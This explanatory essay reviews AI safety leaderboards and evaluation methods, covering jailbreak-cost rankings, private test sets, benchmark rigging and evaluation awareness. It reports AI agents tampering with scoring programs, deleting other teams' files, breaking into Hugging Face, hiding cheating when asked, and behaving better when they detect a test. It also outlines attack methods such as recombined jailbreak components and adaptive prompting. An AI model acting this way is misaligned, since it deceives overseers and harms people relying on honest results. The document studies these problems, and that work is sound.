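AILuminate has five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires unsafe responses to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, and the other grades compare a model with a reference system built from small open models. A model is Good if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe responses as the reference. If the reference failed on 4% of prompts, any model between 2% and 6% would be Good. An entrant learns little from such broad grades about the effect of each small change, and Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits overfitting in the same way. Broad grades also keep readers from treating a gap of 0.3 points as important. But one model can give three times as many unsafe responses as another with the same grade, and since only unsafe responses count against a model, one that refused every prompt would be Excellent.

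Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and sells protection for them, keeps all the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private. In early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the benchmarks, run new releases on them and publish every result, so a developer can't withhold a bad score. Coverage is uneven, which limits comparisons. The test of safeguards against chemical misuse covers 54 models, while the test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks covers 20.

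Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money. Using human attackers is a response to a problem with many image-classifier defences, which looked strong only because the standard attacks didn't suit them. Human attackers adapt to the model they are attacking, but an attack reused as a test item isn't adapted to the next model. Models that took part in the competitions may also be at a disadvantage, as GPT-3 was on TruthfulQA, because the attacks were chosen for having worked on those models.

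The tracker's main figure for chemical and biological misuse is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which can make a model look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 25 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. But the chances varied enormously. The 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 1,179 ever succeeded. The success rate of the best attackers would measure the worst case better than an average over everyone.

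Hidden prompts can still leak. When an outside group tests a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every prompt, as companies did on Arena. The developer could easily pick the test prompts out of its ordinary traffic if, for example, one account sent a batch of requests about nerve agents. Generating new prompts for each round, as SSP-Bench does, would make leaked prompts less useful to the developer.

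Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test itself. Researchers found AdvBench's near-duplicates and RewardBench's wrong labels because they could read the items. When items are private, readers have to trust the organisation that wrote them, which may have its own interests. On 2 December 2026, Gray Swan logged the addition of results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company apparently ranks at least one system in which it has a stake. It does publish an independence policy and a way to report errors.

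Private items may not keep a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues rated 60 benchmarks for saturation and found that the 52 public ones and the 8 private ones were about equally saturated. They suggest that once developers know what kind of question a test asks, they can improve their scores without seeing the items. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, so who wrote the questions seemed to matter more than whether they were private.

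Eight private benchmarks are too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy. If about half of each group were saturated, the difference between the two shares would have a 95% margin of error of about 37 percentage points. Most of the 60 benchmarks also tested capability, not safety. The comparison was of saturation, which private items can't prevent if models really improve. Secrecy addresses contamination, which the saturation index doesn't measure. A score of 99% on items that no developer has seen is better evidence than the same score on published items.

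### Counting harmless requests

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index that counts answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), lists five component tests. Four are versions of public benchmarks (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The company built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack methods.

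The score is a "refusal-weighted mean" of two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. Refusals count for more because the index covers very serious harms. The size of that extra weight can decide the ranking. In an ordinary weighted average, the score is

S = wR + (1 - w)C,

where R is the refusal rate on harmful requests, C is the share of harmless requests answered, and w is the weight on refusals. Take two invented models:

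| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 99% | 60% | 79.5% | 89.3% |
| Moderate model | 85% | 90% | 87.5% | 86.3% |

The moderate model leads with equal weights, and the strict one leads once refusals count for more than about 68%. A model that refused everything would score 75% in the last column. A harmonic mean would prevent that, because it falls to zero if either rate does. A buyer can avoid choosing weights by looking at the two rates separately.

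Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This should avoid most disputes over labels, such as whether a model may give tips on using adult dating apps. But AdvBench showed that models already refuse plain requests for the worst harms very reliably, so scores on the index could reach their ceiling sooner. Developers can also train on the four public tests and on "common" methods of attack. The company plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks.

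The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but tests open-weight models without a separate safety classifier, because an attacker can download an open model and leave the classifier out. This is a fair way to estimate misuse by a determined person. It is less useful to a company that plans to run an open model behind a classifier, because the ranking compares the model alone with other firms' complete products.

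Some of the launch partners build models. Artificial Analysis developed an accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and its other supporters include AI21, NAVER, Nous Research and Reflection. According to the launch article, the first version of the index concentrates on the harms that industry partners identified as most concerning. Firms whose products may appear in the ranking have therefore helped to decide what it measures. This doesn't necessarily bias the scores, and companies that deploy models know a good deal about misuse. Gray Swan is another supporter, so the two rankings aren't fully independent.

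### The price of a reliable break

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 with four models. Instead of a percentage, each model gets a price: what an attacker would have to spend to find a method that reliably defeats its safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the team estimated it:

1. It broke known attacks down into their basic components and wrote a program that recombines them into a vast range of new ones.
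2. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against the four models under identical conditions, in areas such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks.
3. It counted an attack as reliable if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.
4. It calculated what finding such an attack would cost someone with the same program.

The third step excludes lucky successes, which matter less because an attacker planning something complicated needs many answers. To see how a price differs from a refusal rate, suppose that each candidate attack costs $2 to try. If one candidate in 100 is reliable, an attacker will spend about $200 on average before finding one. If better safeguards reduce that to one in 1,000, the price rises to $2,000. As percentages, the two versions block 99% and 99.9% of candidates, a gap that would look trivial near the ceiling of an ordinary benchmark.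 (FAR.AI's own calculation is more detailed than this.)

The price scale also has a ceiling, set by how much testing FAR.AI does. The four prices ran from $58 to more than $14,000. The upper figure applies to two models for which the team found no reliable attack, so the leaderboard doesn't show which of them is harder to break.

A price from this program is also only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest possible attack. The headline figures are for an attacker with little skill, and for some models, expert help multiplied the number of reliable attacks by about ten. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded from work on image classifiers that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, and the same objection applies to a program that recombines known components. A developer could get a much higher price by blocking those components and still be vulnerable to a new kind of attack. FAR.AI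 withheld some attacks, which makes it harder for developers to fit their defenses to the list. The price also doesn't measure how a model handles harmless requests, so a model that refused most questions about chemistry could look very secure.

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. The standard relies only on defences that at least some developers already use in their products. Failing it is therefore strong evidence that a developer has left out a known protection, though passing it doesn't certify a model as secure. Unlike a ranking, a pass mark gives developers no reason to chase a tiny lead over a rival, but it can't require more than the best of them already do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says FAR.AI will raise the standard as attacks and defences change.

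### How many datasets must a developer train on?

Another possible defence is to combine so many tests that training on one or two isn't enough to put a model first. How well this works depends on how the tests are combined. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a leaderboard as an election, with the datasets as voters and the models as candidates. Training on a dataset is like bribing a voter to rank one candidate first. The paper then calculates the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model at the top of the leaderboard.

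Three invented models and five invented datasets are enough to show the idea:

| Dataset | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| 2 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| 3 | 86 | 84 | 82 |
| 4 | 84 | 82 | 80 |
| 5 | 82 | 80 | 30 |
| Mean | 86.0 | 84.0 | 72.2 |

Model C is last on every dataset. Suppose its developer can raise its score to 100 on any dataset by training on it, without affecting the others. The number of datasets needed depends on the rule:

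- **Mean score: one dataset.** Training on dataset 5 adds 70 points there and lifts C's mean to 86.2, just above A's.
- **Median score: three datasets.** A's median is 86, so C needs at least three scores of 86 or more, and it starts with none.
- **Pairwise majority: three datasets.** A model wins under this rule if it beats each rival on most of the datasets.
- **Mean win rate: four datasets.** This is the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over the datasets. After training on three, C has a win rate of 60% and A has 70%. After four, C has 80% and A has 60%.

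The mean is easy to manipulate here because improving one very low score can raise it a lot. Under the win rate, a 70-point gain on a dataset counts the same as a 6-point gain if both move C from last place to first.

Gordienko and colleagues made the same calculation for two real leaderboards of capability tests. One had 22 models' results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The other had 4,507 models' results on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. For a typical model, the number needed to reach first place was:

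| Rule | MMLU subjects (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard tasks (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate was clearly the hardest to manipulate on both benchmarks. However, these figures describe the typical model, which is far from first place, and a developer tempted to cheat may well have a model close to the top. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would have been enough for three of the 22 models to reach first place under the mean. Under the win rate, the only such model was the one already in first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, five tasks were enough for about 1% of models under the mean, 0.5% under the win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. For models near the top, the win rate therefore had no clear advantage over a majority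 rule.

They also proved that finding the cheapest set of datasets under the win rate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary software found exact answers for both leaderboards.

The win rate has drawbacks too. A model's score depends on which other models are in the ranking, so adding a weak model can change the order of two strong ones. The win rate also counts a narrow lead the same as a wide one, so on a saturated test such as SimpleSafetyTests, a single response could move a model past dozens of rivals. Partly for these reasons, Stanford's HELM project, which used the win rate at first, switched to the mean for its capability ranking in 2025.

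Safety tests probably offer less protection than these counts suggest. The calculation assumes that training on one dataset leaves scores on the others unchanged. But HarmBench and SORRY-Bench largely measure the same thing, so a developer that makes its model stricter will raise its scores on both. Three of HELM Safety's five tests reward only harmless responses to harmful or provocative prompts, so one change could win three votes at once. To make manipulation harder, a safety leaderboard would need tests where raising one score tends to lower another, such as HarmBench and OR-Bench. On the other hand, training on leaked items seldom produces a perfect score, and it can make a model worse at other things. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour a developer who cheats.

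### Can models recognise a test?

None of these designs hides the fact that a conversation is a test. A model that recognizes it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could behave well on private prompts and differently in ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including chats and coding sessions, and asked each model which kind each transcript was. They asked up to five versions of the question and scored each transcript by the model's share of "test" answers. They reported the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

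The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.89 could mean correctly identifying about 80% of tests while misclassifying about 20% of real conversations as tests. A model that behaved better whenever it classified a conversation as a test would then also behave better in about a fifth of its real conversations.

The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's other models. Size may explain part of this, because Anthropic's lowest result came from Haiku, its small model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that evaluation awareness grows steadily with size in open-weight models.

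Questions that work well for one model can do little better than chance for another, and using a fixed set lowered the measured AUROC by up to 0.08. Scores also depend on which model wrote the real conversations, which accounted for 11% of the variation. All the models rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. This effect can change how models rank by awareness, so Li and colleagues adjust for it. The 2025 benchmark they build on reported an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

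An AUROC from direct questions measures how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but not how often it considers the possibility unprompted. A model's written reasoning gives some sign of that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being in a test in up to a third of the runs in one set of experiments on scheming. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates can greatly understate recognition, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by examining models' internal activity. A simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each.

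The ability to detect safety tests isn't confined to a few companies. A lab called Neo Research found that Chinese models had gone from almost no measured awareness of being tested to near the American level within months, as reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

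None of these measurements compares how often models recognise public and private test items. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while working through a public test of web searching, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model can't do that with a test whose items and answers have never been online, but it can still notice an artificial scenario or an oddly neat request. A fair comparison would need public and private prompts written to the same specification. AILuminate's practice and official sets come close to that, and Li and colleagues' method could be run on both.

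### Does recognising a test change what models do?

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a leaderboard only if it affects the score. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Some of the evidence comes from experiments on a model's internal workings, including one that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, discussed in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. This would be expected if suspicion had been improving its behavior, although suppressing such features may also affect other things.

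According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic later reported that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. These figures are estimates made by a language model from readings of the tested model's internal activity. cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't correct the published safety scores.

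Two experiments in November 2026 changed what models were told and seemed to reach opposite results. One of them, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used a task that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53%, down from 57%, a change that could be chance. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

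Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, moving the success rate substantially one way when the stated purpose was correct and the other way when it was wrong. This may explain the apparent conflict, because peralice's line also revealed the purpose. An agent that knows someone is measuring its behaviour has a reason to avoid shortcuts, while one that knows only that it is in a test may assume that the test is about finishing the job.

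Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, also compared tests with real use, in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. So evaluation awareness doesn't always raise a model's score, and a safety ranking could place a model too low because it misunderstood the test. The tests may have been harder than the real situations, as Recht and colleagues' new pictures were, but that can't explain the results of the experiment with stated purposes, which used the same tests throughout.

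If the effect can raise or lower scores and differs between models, it can also change their ranking, and no single correction would fix the ranking. The statistical audit for selective caution would work poorly on a model that recognises every item as a test.

OpenAI's answer is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that removes identifying details from these conversations, keeps the opening fixed and has a new model continue from there. The prompts look real because they come from real use, but traces of the original writer may remain. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with a new model's text, the original writer's style still affected how test-like the conversations seemed.

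The larger drawback for a public leaderboard is the lack of access. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get this kind of evidence, because users' conversations are private. Outside groups already depend on developers' goodwill to test unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers told Axios they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks.

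## Evidence on whether ranking makes systems safer

Private prompts and dollar prices make it harder to tune a model to a leaderboard, but they don't show whether a low rank leads a developer to build a safer model. Answering that would require knowing how safe the models would have been without the ranking.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers can't observe the same company both with and without a ranking, so they have to infer the effect from changes in test results. An improvement is good evidence that a ranking worked if it meets four conditions:

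- It appears on new test items or against attackers who devise new attacks.
- It is in the property that the leaderboard ranks.
- It begins after the ranking's publication.
- It is larger than the improvement in comparable properties that nobody ranks.

The last condition helps rule out other causes. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models on requests about chemical weapons but not explosives. If refusals of new requests then rise by 10 points for chemical weapons and 9 points for explosives, most of the gain probably came from something other than the leaderboard, such as a new law or better general safety training.

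A higher score on the ranked test isn't enough, because a developer can get one by training on the test's items or on the attacks it uses. Results for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), show how much the type of attack matters. *aiXamine* (2026) scored three versions against jailbreaks. Higher is safer:

| Attack | Grok 3 | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken (ready-made prompts) | 68.4 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
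| Cipher (requests in code) | 73.7 | 99.7 | 97.1 |
| PAIR (adapts to the model) | 0.0 | 23.0 | 38.0 |
| Average | 47.4 | 73.2 | 78.1 |

Grok 4.1 scored near the maximum on the two sets of direct attacks but still did badly against PAIR, a program that revises its prompt when the model refuses. The 38-point gain on PAIR suggests that some of the improvement was real. But the scores don't show that a ranking caused it, since xAI may have improved its safety training for other reasons.

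### Safeguards that take longer to break

The clearest evidence of real improvement comes from experts who attack each new model from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Using a publicly known weakness, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a method that reliably got the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse. Doing the same with the later system took more than seven hours and required a new method.

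The expert eventually succeeded, as the Institute had with every system it had tested. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the Institute doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether one company improved or two companies differed.

This improvement happened without a ranking from the Institute, which says its report isn't meant to compare specific models or developers. The Institute credits extra layers of defence, including new forms of safety training and separate monitors that check conversations as they happen. It concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and resources the company puts into them. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

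Companies had several reasons to make that effort. The Institute works with them privately to find and fix weaknesses, so they get outside scrutiny without being publicly ranked. The companies' own policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and recent models have begun to cross some of them. Governments also increasingly expect strong safeguards.

Safeguards also differ by subject. According to the summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the Institute's Xander Davies, breaking a model takes five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Part of the gap may exist because a strict filter for biological misuse would block fewer harmless requests. But the gap also suggests that safeguards improve most where companies concentrate their work. A ranking could help by shifting that work, although companies seem to have put biological misuse first because of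 how much harm it could do.

### Two models that held and two that broke

FAR.AI's leaderboard revealed a large gap between companies in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted universal jailbreaks, attacks that work reliably across an area such as hacking. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced attacker:

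| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For hacking alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok at $24. Scoring errors can't explain the gap. When Timm and colleagues checked their automatic judges against human labels, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

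The zeros for the other two models cover only fixed attacks, because Timm and colleagues left out those that adapt to a model's responses.

A separate monthly ranking by F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, shows a similar divide. In July, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93 for security and Grok 4.3 scored 16. The difference between companies therefore seems real and not a result of FAR.AI's method.

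FAR.AI's ranking can't have caused that difference, because the team tested all the models before publishing it. The team also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced such defences with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent that July.

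Earlier public rankings don't explain the gap well either, since Google and xAI could see them too. Regulation is also a weak explanation, because all four companies are American and face broadly similar laws. Differences in internal policy and investment explain the gap better. Those differences may reflect outside pressure, which some companies respond to more than others.

The July results are more useful as a baseline for later tests. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier. So xAI had fixed one weakness before the leaderboard existed. A similar fix in a later version would therefore be weak evidence that the ranking had an effect.

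### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, also ranks AI agents by how often they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the agent's work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

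The results differ enormously between models. Some of the rates below come from Gray Swan itself and the others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
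| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is too small to be meaningful, though a gap as large as 1% to 50% is far too big to be chance.

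The new ranking can't explain these results, because the models came out before it did. Cheating by agents was already a well-known problem. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In September, MIRI's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) found that modern agents often cheat, sometimes even when told not to.

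The Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI an obvious reason to reduce cheating, and its models had the lowest rates by December. But without earlier results on the same test, nobody outside the company can tell whether its rate fell after July. Every developer also had a reason to reduce cheating, since customers have little use for an agent that fakes its results. New state laws require leading developers to publish safety reports, but they apply to Google and SpaceXAI as well as OpenAI.

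Internal policy can't be the whole explanation, because Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. They may differ in size or training as well as in age. Google's models already varied this much before the ranking existed, so a single low score from the next Gemini or Grok would be weak evidence that the ranking had an effect. Some low rates may also reflect evaluation awareness, as in peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2.

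### Have companies responded to their ranks?

FAR.AI hopes that its leaderboard will make security "a race worth winning", but there seems to be no documented case of a company changing its safeguards because of its place in any of the 2026 rankings. Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah said the July results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that the company was constantly improving its safeguards, but didn't announce a change in response to the ranking. Anthropic attributed its good result to sustained investment, and SpaceXAI did not comment.

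These statements don't rule out a response. Timm and colleagues sent developers an unredacted version of their report before publishing it, partly to help them improve security, and a company could have used it without saying so. But if a later Grok resisted the same attacks, the private report might have contributed more than the public rank. A published re-test with new attacks would show whether safeguards had improved, even if it couldn't show why, but none seems to exist.

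In Gray Swan's November 2026 tests of newer models, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%. Google's model was still the easier one to break, but showing whether Google had improved since July would require a comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same test.

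F5 Labs' ranking is more useful for following changes because it comes out every month. According to F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, GPT-5.5's score rose from 65.35 in June 2026 to 78.47 in July. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards around the model, or the test may have become easier. The scores of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano also rose, by 3.6 and 1.4 points, which fits an easier test but could equally reflect separate improvements. F5 Labs gives no cause for the changes, but it could help separate these explanations by running the June attacks again in July.

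The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades for their safety practices, including how they assess risks and what they publish. Companies could respond more visibly to these grades than to test scores, since they can publish a missing policy within weeks. However, there seems to be no documented case in which a company clearly changed a practice between editions because of its grade. A company that published a new policy after a bad grade might have been responding to a new law or a public scandal. Stronger evidence would be an internal document that cited the grade, or a pattern of companies fixing graded practices while leaving similar ungraded ones alone.

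Meta changed Llama 2 after critics said it refused too many harmless requests. This is a clearer case of a company acting on outside testing, but Meta wasn't responding to a ranking.

### What benchmark developers say

A ranking can have little direct influence if companies base their safety decisions on other evidence. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held between November 2025 and January 2026, with five people who had built safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia. Those in industry said that their companies needed safety tests to make important decisions, but used internal tests rather than published benchmarks. The internal tests drew on records of real use, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

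One participant from industry said companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". He saw no clear consequences for a good or bad score, except that a company could say its product was fine. Another worried that published benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety, but also thought the benchmarks could help outsiders hold companies to account.

The participants often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had planned to keep improving his but got so little feedback that he lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published because he expected models to learn the prompts. The others hadn't updated theirs since publication and didn't plan to, even though they knew about leaked test items and saturation. By contrast, they described the internal tests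 used in industry as changing constantly.

Five interviews can't show how common these practices are. Li and colleagues found participants mainly through their own contacts and social media, not by random sampling. Even if the four people in industry had been chosen at random and had all given the same answer, the share of all such developers who would give that answer could be as low as 47% at the usual 95% confidence level. The participants' benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so their experience may not apply to safeguards against weapons or hacking.

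If their account is typical, public rankings may have little effect, good or bad. A company that decides on a release using internal tests has less reason to distort its safety training to raise a public score, and a low public score won't necessarily stop the release. Rankings could still matter indirectly. A customer might choose another model, a regulator might ask questions, or a company's safety team might use a bad result to argue for more resources. Interviews with people who approve releases would be better evidence on this than interviews with people who build benchmarks.

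### A study that could answer the question

An organisation that runs a leaderboard could test the effect of ranking directly. The essential step is to decide at random which harms to rank, so that the ranked and unranked ones don't differ systematically in other ways. A study could work like this:

1. Choose 12 kinds of harm and arrange them in six pairs, so that current models handle both kinds in a pair about equally well.
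2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which kind to rank.
3. Write a pool of test prompts for every kind. For the ranked kinds, split the pool at random into a published set and a withheld set. For the unranked kinds, withhold everything.
4. Score current models on all the sets before launching the leaderboard.
5. Publish a ranking based on the published sets, and score every new release on all the sets for two years.

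Splitting the prompts at random makes the published and withheld sets equally hard on average, which Recht and colleagues couldn't guarantee when they collected new pictures for old image tests. To limit leaks, the organisers should use a fresh random batch of withheld prompts for each round. Each set should also include harmless requests that count towards the score, to discourage over-refusal.

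Let P be the average change in score on the published prompts, W the change on withheld prompts about ranked harms, and U the change on withheld prompts about unranked harms. P - W then estimates how much of the gain came from fitting the published prompts, and W - U estimates how much the ranking improved safety on the harms it covered. These invented results, in percentage points, show what different patterns would mean:

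| P | W | U | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | +11 | +3 | The ranking made models safer |
| +12 | +3 | +3 | The ranking mainly rewarded fitting the test |
| +12 | +7 | +3 | It did both, with 5 points from fitting and 4 from greater safety |
| +12 | +12 | +12 | Something else improved safety in general |
| +12 | +8 | -4 | Developers moved effort away from unranked harms |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | The ranking had little effect |

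When U falls, W - U overstates the benefit. In the fifth row, W - U is 12 points, but models improved by only 8 points on the ranked harms and got worse on the others.

The fourth row is hard to interpret because a ranking could lead developers to adopt training that also reduces unranked harms. Choosing harms that companies defend separately would reduce this problem, and such harms exist, since the Institute found that some monitors cover only one category of request. The organisers could also check whether scores rose faster after the launch than before it, although a new law or a major incident at the same time would make that comparison less reliable.

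The small number of harms would be more of a problem than the number of prompts. With 1,000 withheld prompts in each group and scores near 90%, chance differences between prompts would give W - U a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points for a single developer. But each kind of harm may also improve or worsen for reasons unrelated to the ranking. If the ranking had no effect, the ranked harm would still improve more in all six pairs about 1.6% of the time, and in at least five of the six about 11% of the time. One pair that went the other way would therefore leave the result in doubt, so a study with ten or more pairs would be much more convincing.

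Fixed prompts would also miss new methods of attack. Twice a year, the organisers could give experts the same number of hours to break each model on ranked and unranked harms, without telling them which were which. If models became harder to break on the ranked harms but not on the unranked ones, that would be stronger evidence that ranking makes systems safer than any change in refusal rates.

MLCommons' AILuminate already includes much of what such a study needs: 12 kinds of hazard, and both practice and private prompts. The main obstacle would be leaving half the hazards out of the public results for two years. If testers found a dangerous weakness in an unranked area, they would have to tell the developer privately. The study would then compare public ranking with private reporting, which may be more useful to organisations that already do both.
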